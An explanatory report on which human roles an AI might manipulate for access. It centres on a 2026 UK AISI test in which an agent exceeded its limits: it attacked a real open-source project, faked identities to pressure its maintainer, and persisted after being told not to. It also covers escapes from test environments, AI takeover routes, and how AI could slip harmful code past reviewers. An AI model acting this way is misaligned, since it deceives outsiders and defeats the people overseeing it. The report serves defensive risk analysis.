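# High-leverage roles as targets of AI manipulation

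## Why an AI would need particular people

Some jobs let one person, or very few people, supply or block a critical step in a dangerous undertaking. An engineer at an AI company may be able to copy its most advanced model, and an employee at a firm that makes DNA to order may be the one who can stop a shipment. AI risk researchers worry that an AI system pursuing aims nobody gave it, and unable to achieve them alone, might deceive or pressure people in these high-leverage roles into helping. For years the worry rested mostly on argument and laboratory tests. In July 2026, a British government test produced a small but real case of an AI agent trying, unsuccessfully, to manipulate a stranger for the access that person's role could provide.

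### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most advanced AI models for the British government, was measuring how well seven of them could hack. Each model ran as an agent, which means it worked through a long task by itself using software tools. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. They took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic offers for cybersecurity work, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 were part of a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, so they are not 19 independent breaches.

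That agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into open-source software, which anyone may read and propose changes to, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It planned to corrupt the software, wait for a machine inside the range to install the update, and take over that machine. The project had no connection with AISI or the test. The agent had found it through a chance match of names while searching the internet for anything connected with its exercise.

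The agent needed a volunteer maintainer's approval to get its code into the software. It submitted the code and invented identities to vouch for it and press the maintainer to accept it. A student who came across the exchange warned publicly that the code was malicious. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* recounts that the student didn't know the accounts arguing back belonged to an AI, and began to doubt the finding after two of them disagreed with it. A test of the code in isolation confirmed the warning, and the maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, more because of human vigilance than any technical barrier.

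Two other incidents had been disclosed in the three weeks before. OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment and into another company's systems, and Anthropic's compromised three real organizations after someone left internet access open by mistake. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* contrasted these with the AISI case, in which the main strategy was social, targeting people and not only software flaws.

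The conditions were unusual, and AISI was open about its part in them. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking in the public versions. Open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the rules. This does not fully explain the agents' conduct, because AISI saw the same conduct in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training.

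It was also unclear whether the agent took its targets for real people. Its written reasoning supported both readings, and in August AISI could not say which was right. By October this was less uncertain. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the episode in simulation from the moment before the agent submitted its code. A long-running agent carries forward a summary of its past work, and they edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5, when asked directly, answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 edits. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

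The AISI researchers took this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", because Mythos 5 kept producing bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated and they found no clearly bad arguments for the opposite conclusion. They thought the most likely motive was finishing the assigned task. Much of their evidence is what models wrote about themselves, which is hard to verify, but the experiments still make it less plausible that the agent simply mistook a real person for a simulated one.

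The attack recurred in Anthropic's own replays. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began it in 83 percent of runs from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. These figures are hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its surroundings were fabricated, and the newer Anthropic models, which did best, were also much quicker to suspect a test of their alignment. That suspicion may partly explain their restraint.

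None of this was a bid for power, but how the agent chose its target bears on the larger danger. It picked the maintainer for the access the role carried, because one approval would have put the code on the machines of everyone developing the software and, later, of anyone who downloaded its installers. An AI company or a security ministry listing its critical staff would be unlikely to include an unpaid programmer with no tie to either. The agent was also wrong about the access it would gain, because the software offered no route to the test network. An AI can evidently misjudge who has leverage over its goal and put pressure on someone who has none, and a scheme that protects only the truly critical people would leave that person exposed.

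### Misalignment, manipulation and the people who help

AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, which includes respecting the limits people have given it. Mythos 5 failed to respect those limits, but its final goal, solving the range, was the one its testers had set. An AI system that is misaligned in the stronger sense, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, would have a further reason to influence people covertly, because it could not openly explain why it needed the access. But the July incident suggests that an assigned goal and a blocked path can be enough to lead an AI to manipulate people, even without misalignment of that kind.

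Even an AI system that is very good with computers may need people, because people grant it tools, resources and permissions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the research organization Apollo Research, distinguish what an AI system can do from what its surroundings let it do. The surroundings include its affordances, which are the tools and resources through which it can affect the world, and its permissions, which are what it is authorized to do with them. A system that is short of either can try to get more from whoever grants them, and Stix and colleagues advise planners to allow for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting more.

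For many steps, going through a person is only one of several options, and an AI that is good enough at hacking would presumably use whichever was open. OpenAI's models got out of their sealed environment in July through a previously unknown software flaw, without needing anyone's approval. The agent in the AISI test looked outside the range when it could not solve it from within. Other steps have no obvious technical substitute for a person, such as a minister signing an order, someone doing laboratory work by hand, or an engineer who notices something odd deciding whether to report it.

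The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest argument and leaves people with beliefs they authentically endorse, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about where the line falls. Questions of access need a somewhat broader definition: getting a person to act through deception, pressure, inducement or misleading persuasion. Someone who takes a bribe or gives in to a threat may fully understand the situation and still grant access.

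That is also why it matters whether a helper is witting or unwitting. A witting helper knows what the help is for, while an unwitting one has been deceived by the AI. If the change had gone through, the maintainer would have been an unwitting helper who thought they were accepting an ordinary contribution from a stranger. Anthropic (2026) recounts a separate case in which a maintainer of another open-source library rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack to force a reversal. Someone who gave in to that pressure might not be deceived about anything.

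Willing helpers and deceived ones call for different defenses. Vetting, which means checking someone's background, ties and conduct, is meant to find people who might knowingly betray a trust. It helps much less when someone lies to an honest employee. The obvious remedies there are having a second person check the request and confirming who is making it.

### Three routes to a takeover

A takeover route is a sequence of steps by which an AI could gain power that people cannot take back. AISI's incident falls short of this because AISI contained it within about an hour of discovering it. Stix and colleagues reviewed published definitions of "loss of control" and found that some require there to be no clear path back and others do not. The routes below take the stricter view, and they differ in what the AI mainly relies on to gain power.

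The first route is persuasion. An AI that many organizations already consult for advice gains wider authority by arguing, flattering or misleading. Executives let it run more of the business with fewer checks, and officials come to rely on it for decisions they used to make themselves. Eventually, withdrawing it would require the agreement of people who no longer trust their own judgment over the AI's. People take nearly every step in this process. They approve the deployment, pass the model as safe, sign the order that removes a check, and keep their misgivings private. Bengio and colleagues note that manipulative content could help AI systems evade oversight in such scenarios, although evidence of how well it works outside the laboratory is still limited.

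In the second scenario, the AI relies mainly on cyberattacks. It copies its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to computers its developer does not control. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so switching off the original would no longer be enough to stop it. From those computers, the AI takes over other systems faster than their owners can recover them. The people who could help or stop it include the staff who can reach the weights, the help-desk worker who restores access to a locked account, the maintainer who accepts a change to widely used software, and the cloud operator who sees unexplained activity and can cut it off.

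This route has changed quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that humans were still in the loop of cyberattacks. In their leading example, AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work of an intrusion, and people stepped in only at critical decision points. In the incidents of that summer, agents found their own targets and kept going with nobody directing them. Human attackers are becoming less necessary, but the target still has people who run it, repair it and can turn it off. If an AI no longer needs an accomplice at the keyboard, it may still need to deceive those people.

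In the third route, an AI gains the means to kill or threaten on a large scale, through a biological weapon or control over military force, and uses the damage or the threat to stop people from resisting. Software cannot handle physical material, so for now the AI would need laboratory workers and suppliers, as well as officers with authority over weapons. It would also have to get past people who can refuse, such as the staff who screen orders for synthetic DNA. Several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies were thinking mainly of human misuse. But if expert knowledge becomes easy to get, more of the protection has to come from the people who make, ship and check materials.

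In practice the routes would probably mix, as they did on a tiny scale in July, when an agent used persuasion to help carry out a hack. These routes are still only scenarios. No AI system has attempted a takeover, and Stix and colleagues decline to put a probability on the scenarios they collect. The scenarios are useful for identifying the people an AI would need, because each one includes steps where somebody has to act, make a mistake, or stay quiet.

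The first step is to establish who these people are, and the July target is a reason not to start from seniority or from the payroll of AI companies. Their number depends on whether one counts everyone with relevant access or only the smallest group whose combined access would be enough for a given step. Whether they can be screened and protected depends largely on how many there are. Checks that suit a team of fifty engineers may be impractical to apply to everyone who maintains a piece of public software.

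## What gives a role leverage

One way to find the people an AI would need is to begin with the harm and work backward. An organization chart is a poor starting point, because it shows who reports to whom and not who could copy a file, sign for a delivery or ignore an alarm. Safety engineers have worked backward from accidents since the early 1960s, and computer security specialists do the same with break-ins. Their methods suggest a procedure:

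1. Write down the steps of a takeover route.
2. For each step, list the access it needs, such as permission to read a file, a signature or a key to a laboratory.
3. List everyone who holds that access, including anyone who is not supposed to.
4. Find the smallest groups whose combined access is enough for the step.
5. Rank the roles in those groups by how much difference each one makes.

The access perimeter is everyone whose cooperation, error or silence could supply a critical step. A minimal set is any of the smallest groups within it that could together supply every critical step. Even if the perimeter includes several hundred people, a minimal set may be a single person.

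### Fault trees and attack trees

The idea of a minimal set comes from fault trees, diagrams that start from an unwanted event and branch down into the failures that could cause it. Ericson (1999) credits the technique to H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs, who developed it for the US Air Force around 1961 to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from about 1963, applied it to the same missile. The aim was to calculate the probability of an accidental launch and find the failures that contributed most to it.

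The branches of a fault tree meet at gates. The event above an OR gate happens if any of the events below it happens, and the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, define a minimal cut set as a smallest combination of component failures that together cause the unwanted event. "Smallest" means that every failure in the combination is necessary, so one event can have a minimal cut set of one component and another of five. In their example, a nuclear reactor gets its water through two parallel pumps and a single valve. The water stops if the valve fails closed or if both pumps fail, so the minimal cut sets are the valve alone and the two pumps together. If all three parts are equally reliable, the valve is the greatest concern.

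The same logic applies to people if "yields" replaces "fails", meaning that someone supplies the access, either knowingly or because they were deceived. The analogy is imperfect because Boeing's ground rules treated failures as random, whereas an AI seeking access would choose whom to approach.

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) addresses that difference by using the same AND and OR logic with an attacker's goal at the top. A safe, for example, will open to someone who picks the lock, learns the combination or cuts through the door. The attacker pays for only the cheapest of several alternatives, but for every step that is required. In the paper's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack rises only to $60,000, the cost of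 using threats instead. Likewise, protecting one person raises the cost of an attack only until it is cheaper to target someone else.

Both kinds of tree can be missing branches. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, caution that a fault tree covers only the faults its analyst considers realistic. Schneier recommends asking someone else to add to an attack tree, over several months if necessary, and observes that the parts of a system people worry about are usually not the weak ones. Even a complete tree would leave out people who have no real leverage over an AI's goal but whom it approaches by mistake, like the maintainer in the July incident.

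### Forty-eight people and one step

Suppose any of 40 engineers can copy a model's weights to an outside computer if one of 5 approvers signs off, and any of 3 administrators can do it alone. The perimeter is 48 people. The minimal sets are the 200 possible engineer-approver pairs and each administrator alone.

Suppose also that each person yields with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. That figure is invented, and serves only to show how the arithmetic works. The chance that at least one of n people yields is then

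1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

The chance that the AI manipulates at least one person is 33.1% among the 40 engineers and 4.9% among the 5 approvers. The AI needs one of each, so the engineer-approver path succeeds about 1.6% of the time (0.331 × 0.049). The administrator path succeeds about 3.0% of the time, so on these numbers the three administrators matter more than the other 45 people combined. The chance that at least one of the two paths succeeds is 4.5%.

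Two measures that Stamatelatos and colleagues describe for machine parts can also be used to rank individual roles. The first is how much the overall risk rises if a given failure is certain, and the second is how much it falls if that failure is impossible. Applied to the example, they give the following results.

| Role | Number of holders | Chance the step succeeds if one holder is certain to yield | Chance the step succeeds if no holder can yield |
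|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 40 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| Approver | 5 | 35.1% | 3.0% |
| Administrator | 3 | 100% | 1.6% |

Suppose an action requires one of 40 engineers and one of 5 approvers. An approver matters far more than an engineer, because an AI that has manipulated an approver can try 40 engineers, while one that has manipulated an engineer can try only 5 approvers. Since the action requires both roles, protecting all 5 approvers would reduce the risk as much as protecting all 40 engineers.

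Defenders can also use the tree to work out which people they need to make reliable. Vesely and colleagues define a minimal path set as a smallest combination of events whose non-occurrence guarantees that the unwanted event does not happen. This tree has two such sets. The unwanted event is prevented if the administrators and engineers all hold firm, which is 43 people, or if the administrators and approvers all do, which is 8. A defender who could make those 8 people completely reliable would not need to worry about the engineers, provided the tree had no missing branch. Nobody can make people completely reliable, but a company might have the resources to try with 8 people and not with 48.

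The order of the two paths depends on the invented 1% chance that each person yields. If that chance is 3%, the engineer-approver path succeeds 9.9% of the time and the administrator path 8.7%, so the 45 engineers and approvers together matter more than the three administrators. The order changes at about 2.4%. But one administrator is still worth more to the AI than one approver, and one approver more than one engineer. The formula also assumes that people yield independently, which would not hold if the same false message reached all of them.

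Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, less than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the risk. Those analyses were mostly of machines, and it is an open question whether access in a workforce is equally concentrated. If it is, ranking people is well worth doing, because a short list would cover most of the risk.

### Five factors that change the ranking

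The example assumes that everyone is equally likely to give in to manipulation and that every successful attempt is equally harmful. Real jobs differ, and five factors mostly determine how much leverage a role has.

The most obvious source of leverage is the damage the access permits. Suppose the administrators can reach only an old model, while the engineers and approvers control the newest one. The administrator path is still about 1.8 times as likely to succeed, but if losing the new model would be more than 1.8 times as harmful as losing the old one, the engineers and approvers are the greater concern. Estimates of damage can easily differ by a factor of ten or a hundred, so damage will often outweigh the other considerations.

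A role also loses leverage when other people must agree before its holder can act. If the company required two of its three administrators to act together, the chance that manipulation succeeds through them would fall from 3.0% to 0.03%, and nearly all the remaining risk would lie with the engineers and approvers. Requiring another person's agreement helps only if that person exercises some judgment. If the approvers sign whatever reaches them, manipulation through the engineer-approver path succeeds 33% of the time, the same as if there were no approvers.

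Each person has less leverage when many others can fill the same role. If one of 40 engineers can't be persuaded, the AI's chance of success by that path falls only from 1.62% to 1.59%, because 39 others remain. But having 40 engineers also makes it fairly likely that one of them will yield. When only one person holds a job, that person has more leverage, and the defender has only one person to protect. A software flaw can also substitute for a person, since an AI that can exploit one to get the approval recorded doesn't need an approver.

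People also differ in how much they rely on AI and how easily an AI can reach them. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) divides persuasion into parts: a person and an AI discuss a question, the AI attempts to persuade, and the person is persuaded. An AI can't persuade someone it never deals with, directly or through a false identity. But Levy and colleagues expect people to consult AI systems about the control of AI, including which permissions to give an agent. An approver who reads only an AI-written summary of each request is presumably easier to mislead than one who reads the request. If such reliance raised the approvers' chance of yielding from 1% to 5%, the engineer-approver path would succeed 7.5% of the time, more than twice as often as the administrator path.

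Contact does not guarantee influence, and Levy and colleagues note that a specious argument may even make a reviewer more attentive. The eight researchers they surveyed disagreed about which cases were riskiest, largely because they disagreed about how effective persuasion would be. A ranking that depends heavily on persuasion is therefore uncertain, and it is safer to calculate the ranking under several assumptions about how effective persuasion is.

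Finally, a role's leverage depends on how soon someone would notice the act and reverse it. Boeing's engineers accounted for this in their missile analysis by counting a fault only for as long as it would last. They counted a fault for 48 hours if normal maintenance would find and repair it, and for a full maintenance period if monitoring would not detect it. The same reasoning applies to permissions. One that a daily check would remove is less useful to an AI than one that nobody will look at for a year. Some acts, however, are irreversible. Once an outsider has copied a model's weights, the developer can't make them secret again, and an alarm is useful only if someone responds before the copying finishes. Other things being equal, a role that allows a permanent act in a few minutes should rank above one that requires weeks of visible work.

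### Carrying out a step and stopping it

Some people in a perimeter hold enabling roles, which let them carry out a harmful step, and others hold blocking roles, which let them notice, refuse or stop it. An AI needs someone in an enabling role to act, but it may only need someone in a blocking role to be inattentive. This makes blocking roles easy to overlook, since a list of people who can carry out the step does not include the analyst who reads the logs afterward.

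Each additional person who could carry out the step alone gives the AI another chance, while each one who could stop it adds an obstacle, as long as that person really checks. Organizations can confuse the two. The approvers in the example are there to block bad transfers, but because any one of them is enough, hiring a sixth would raise the chance that at least one yields from 4.9% to 5.9%. Requiring a second approver's signature on each transfer would instead make a bad transfer less likely.

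Some people hold both kinds of role. The July maintainer, for example, could accept or reject the agent's code. The student who raised the alarm had no formal power to do either, but still helped block the attack.

This is one reason to separate formal authority (what the rules entitle someone to do) from practical access (what that person can actually bring about). In the *Position Designation Tool* of the US Office of Personnel Management, which helps set the rules for vetting federal employees, the loosest level of supervision is one in which the superior probably lacks expertise in the technical work and the employee's results normally stand without significant change. The superior has the authority, but the employee in effect makes the decision. Levy and colleagues point out that a research director who seems to be in charge of a decision may be overruled before it takes effect. A ranking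 based on job titles would place both the superior and the director too high.

### How the US government grades jobs

American law already includes part of this procedure. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of National Security Positions* (2015) requires federal agencies to identify every job whose holder could, by the nature of the job, have a material adverse effect on national security, and to grade each job by the worst damage the holder could do. Holders of "noncritical-sensitive" jobs could cause significant or serious damage, holders of "critical-sensitive" jobs exceptionally grave damage, and holders of "special-sensitive" jobs inestimable damage, which the Office of Personnel Management defines as harm too severe to compute or measure. The grade determines how thoroughly the government investigates the holder.

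Access to secrets is one of several grounds for a high grade. The critical-sensitive level also includes people who could independently misuse dangerous biological agents, and people responsible for critical infrastructure who could compromise it "independently without detection". "Independently" and "without detection" correspond to two of the five factors: whether anyone else must agree, and whether anyone would notice. For many jobs, the regulation refers to the holder's "neglect, action, or inaction", so it covers blocking roles as well as enabling ones. It also covers people who audit or investigate sensitive work. A *Glossary* for the grading system adds an adjustment for supervision, which ranges from continuing review by a technical expert to occasional review by someone with no relevant expertise.

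The system has gaps when the threat is an AI looking for helpers. Its published criteria do not cover how many other people could do the same thing or how much the holder relies on AI. Agencies also grade one job at a time, so they can miss a dangerous combination. The three administrators in the example would probably get a high grade for what each can do alone, but an engineer and an approver who can do the same damage together might each get a low one.

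The rules apply to the executive branch, and agencies may extend them to contractors. They do not cover most employees of AI companies or the volunteers who maintain public software. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes that AI companies likewise match their scrutiny to each employee's access. The few people who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards would be in the top tier, above those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities.

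Putting every doubtful job in the top tier causes problems of its own. OPM's *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan* warns agencies that grading a job too high wastes money and investigators' time, though grading it too low leaves them exposed. The same applies to a company deciding whom to protect. If all 48 people in the example count as critical, the 8 who matter most get only a share of the attention.

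### Three hard cases

The procedure selects roles by the access a step needs, so it can include an executive's assistant, who has little formal authority and would be missing from a list of decision-makers. If the step needs an instruction from the executive's account, and the assistant can send messages from it, then the assistant is a full substitute for the executive and forms a minimal set alone. If the people receiving the instruction always confirm it with the executive in person, the assistant no longer forms such a set. The assistant may still have a blocking role by deciding which warnings the executive sees. The assistant's place in the ranking therefore depends mostly on other people's habits, and it can change while the job stays the same.

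A departing employee has the same access as before until their last account is closed, so they belong on the list during that time. They should come off it afterward only if the organization has closed every account and recovered every device. They will still have their knowledge, which may matter for some steps. Vesely and colleagues advise analysts to set limits in time as well as space, and to review a system's boundaries whenever it enters a new phase or its design changes. By that standard, the organization should review the list at every departure, promotion or reorganization, because an annual count of staff would miss an account that stayed open a month too long.

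The third case is an AI agent that takes over a former employee's work and permissions. A list of access would show that software now holds those permissions, whereas a list of people would only lose the employee's name. If a misaligned agent had inherited an approver's permissions in the example, it would need only one of the 40 engineers to yield, and it would have a 33% chance of success by that path. With an administrator's permissions, it wouldn't need anyone to yield. The same would be true if it controlled two agents, one with an engineer's permissions and the other with an approver's, even though the company's records would show two separate parties to the transfer.

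When an agent's permissions let it take a step without anyone's help, protecting staff against manipulation does not prevent the step itself. The only people who still have leverage are those who can refuse the agent those permissions, monitor how it uses them, or revoke them.

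## Engineers, executives, safety evaluators and data labelers

At an AI company, engineers and security staff usually grant an agent's permissions, monitor how it uses them and revoke them. Others influence a model without controlling its permissions. Executives decide whether to release it, safety evaluators test it for dangerous abilities, and data labelers write or judge some of the examples it learns from. A misaligned AI could benefit from the help of any of these people, but a single engineer may be able to do things that a single labeler almost certainly can't.

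### Engineers and security staff

Engineers hold most of the company's enabling access. Some can copy the weights, which nobody can undo. Some can change the training code, which affects what the next model learns. For an AI that wanted its goals to outlast it, a small change to that code might be more useful than a stolen copy of itself, although colleagues could still find the change and retrain the model. Others can grant permissions, such as letting an agent reach the internet or a database. Granting a permission takes minutes, and months may pass before anyone reviews it.

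Companies do not guard all of this equally well. A Reuters investigation that NDTV published in late 2026 reported that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The code's complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps the weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict access controls.

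*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, written for the research organization RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), explains why model weights are easier to guard than know-how. A company can keep weights on secured servers, but its techniques are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, so many more people can give away a technique than can copy the weights. A rival company would want the techniques, but a misaligned AI working inside the company may well have read the code already and would probably have more use for the weights and the permissions.

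Whether one engineer can take such a step alone depends on the company's controls. After its models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, OpenAI put stronger barriers around risky work, designed so that a single compromise would not be enough to open a path to the internet or other internal networks (an AND gate, in fault-tree terms). But these barriers constrain software, and whoever administers them can presumably still open them.

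An engineer can also provide a critical step by accident. The people who spoke to Reuters said that OpenAI's employees often modified internal tools, including the sealed environments where they test new models, and that the company did not always check the modified versions for security flaws. OpenAI says it now reviews these tools regularly.

Security staff, who see the logs and alarms, are mostly in blocking roles. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, before the models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. People in blocking roles can evidently fail by overlooking a warning, and a plausible excuse from the AI would make that more likely.

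AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so engineers increasingly approve work done by an AI, which makes them more like the approvers in the earlier example. An AI trying to change the training code can write the change itself instead of persuading someone else to write it. It then needs only the approval of someone who may be reading the AI's own description of what the change does.

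Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a harmful change gets past review. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer catches 95% of harmful changes. If an AI submits 20 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Each rejected change also gives the engineer a chance to realize what the AI is doing, so persistence helps the AI only if the rejected changes look like honest mistakes, which they might, since such mistakes are common in code.

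Security work is moving in the same direction. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI expects AI models to eventually run most of its security operations, including defense against other models. An analyst would then spend less time reading alerts and more time reading a model's conclusions about them.

### Two criminal cases

Human insiders have already taken confidential information from AI companies, or been accused of trying to. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning. The charges concerned Google's chips and the software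 that joins thousands of them into one machine, not model weights.

Google discovered the uploads when Ding transferred another batch of files while in China, according to HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*. This was roughly a year and a half after the first upload. The indictment also alleged that another employee regularly scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance to hide Ding's absence. That employee may have known nothing about the files and would not necessarily have been on a list of people with access to them. But the scans made Google's attendance record false, and Google might have asked questions sooner if the record had been accurate.

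A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft counts stood. Ding received a sentence of 12 months minus one day, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and has appealed.

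The second case has not reached trial. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of illegally intercepting conversations. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the complaint. OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, about two days after it was installed. Camera footage showed the engineer, who had no authority to take part in meetings there, near the room on several dates. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had improperly taken weights, source code or customer data, according to Yeni Safak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*.

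The engineer has pleaded not guilty. In November a judge granted bail and said there was no "spy story" in the case so far, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence of espionage. They also said that one of the engineer's devices held 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and that the engineer's computer held trade-secret material. In December they asked the judge to revoke the release because of the engineer's ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

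If the allegations are true, the engineer sought secrets that people were saying aloud, which computer permissions could not protect. According to a court filing that NDTV describes, the engineer also used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to look up which OpenAI officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers. An AI system that can search a company's documents on behalf of any employee could presumably find out for itself who attends which meetings.

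Neither case proves that a government recruited an insider, but outsiders were courting both engineers. A Chinese technology company was discussing a senior post with Ding within weeks of the first upload, and the court filing describes regular contact between the OpenAI engineer and a Saudi royal who was recruiting for a new AI venture. Experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker they considered, from least to most capable. The evidence is fairly strong that outsiders want what these engineers know, but weaker that spies have obtained it through them.

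An attacker may be able to use an employee's access without the employee's cooperation. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached the shared code repository. Those employees had leverage because of the access their accounts gave.

### Executives

Executives at an AI company decide when a model is ready for release, whether to publish its weights, how freely staff may use it inside the company, and how much money and computing power go to safety work. Engineers carry out these decisions, so an executive rarely needs to work on a computer system directly to change what a model can do. If a misaligned AI persuaded an engineer to copy the weights against company rules, an alarm for unauthorized copying might go off. That alarm would not help if the AI persuaded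 an executive to publish the weights, because the copying would then be authorized.

Executives can also take away other people's power to block actions. In the earlier example, an executive who dropped the approval rule to meet a deadline would make manipulation through the engineers about 20 times as likely to succeed, probably without considering that the change affects who can steal a model. Cutting a safety budget weakens oversight more slowly, by leaving fewer people to read the logs and repeat the tests.

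How much an executive can do alone depends on the company's board and internal rules. Colleagues would usually notice a major decision, but they might not be able to reverse it or even agree that it was a mistake. According to an investigation NDTV published, some OpenAI staff raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board before it launched ChatGPT in 2022, and came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security.

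Outsiders trying to judge whether an executive has weakened a company's defenses can find it hard to establish even the basic facts. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in late July, weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team.

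The same authority makes executives the strongest blockers in the company. OpenAI paused some training runs in August because they might cause cybersecurity problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*. That month a senior executive also moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. A security analyst who saw the same danger could have recommended either step but probably could not have ordered it.

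Executives need an accurate picture of the model to use that authority well, and most of their information about it comes from other people. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. If a misaligned AI wanted to be released and its developer already thought it weaker than it was, it would only have to leave the mistake uncorrected.

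Threats are another way to influence an executive. In The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, a former CIA officer who now works for a security firm describes attempts to exploit companies by blackmailing or coercing their executives. A former security chief at the chip-equipment maker ASML guesses that 90% of companies ignore the danger of a spy ensnaring an executive. This is the impression of one person who now works in the security business. But a recruiter in the same report points out that security teams can't veto how executives behave, so the people with the most authority may be under the fewest constraints.

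### Safety evaluators

Executives rely on evaluators to find out what a model can do. Some evaluators work for the developer, and others for outside organizations such as AISI and Apollo Research. Internal evaluators usually see more, but the company pays them and their managers may overrule them. External evaluators are more independent, though not fully. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that when outside assessors use a developer's non-public information, the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

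What evaluators can detect depends on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this access into three levels. With "black-box" access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. This can reveal dangerous abilities before release, but it is less useful for showing that a model lacks them, because a model that fails a task may be refusing or performing below its ability. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. With "white-box" access, the evaluator can examine all of the model's internal workings and train it further to see what it can be made to do.

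Evaluators also often have little time. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas some outside assessments last more than 20 working days. Evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model and rerun them if a result looks odd.

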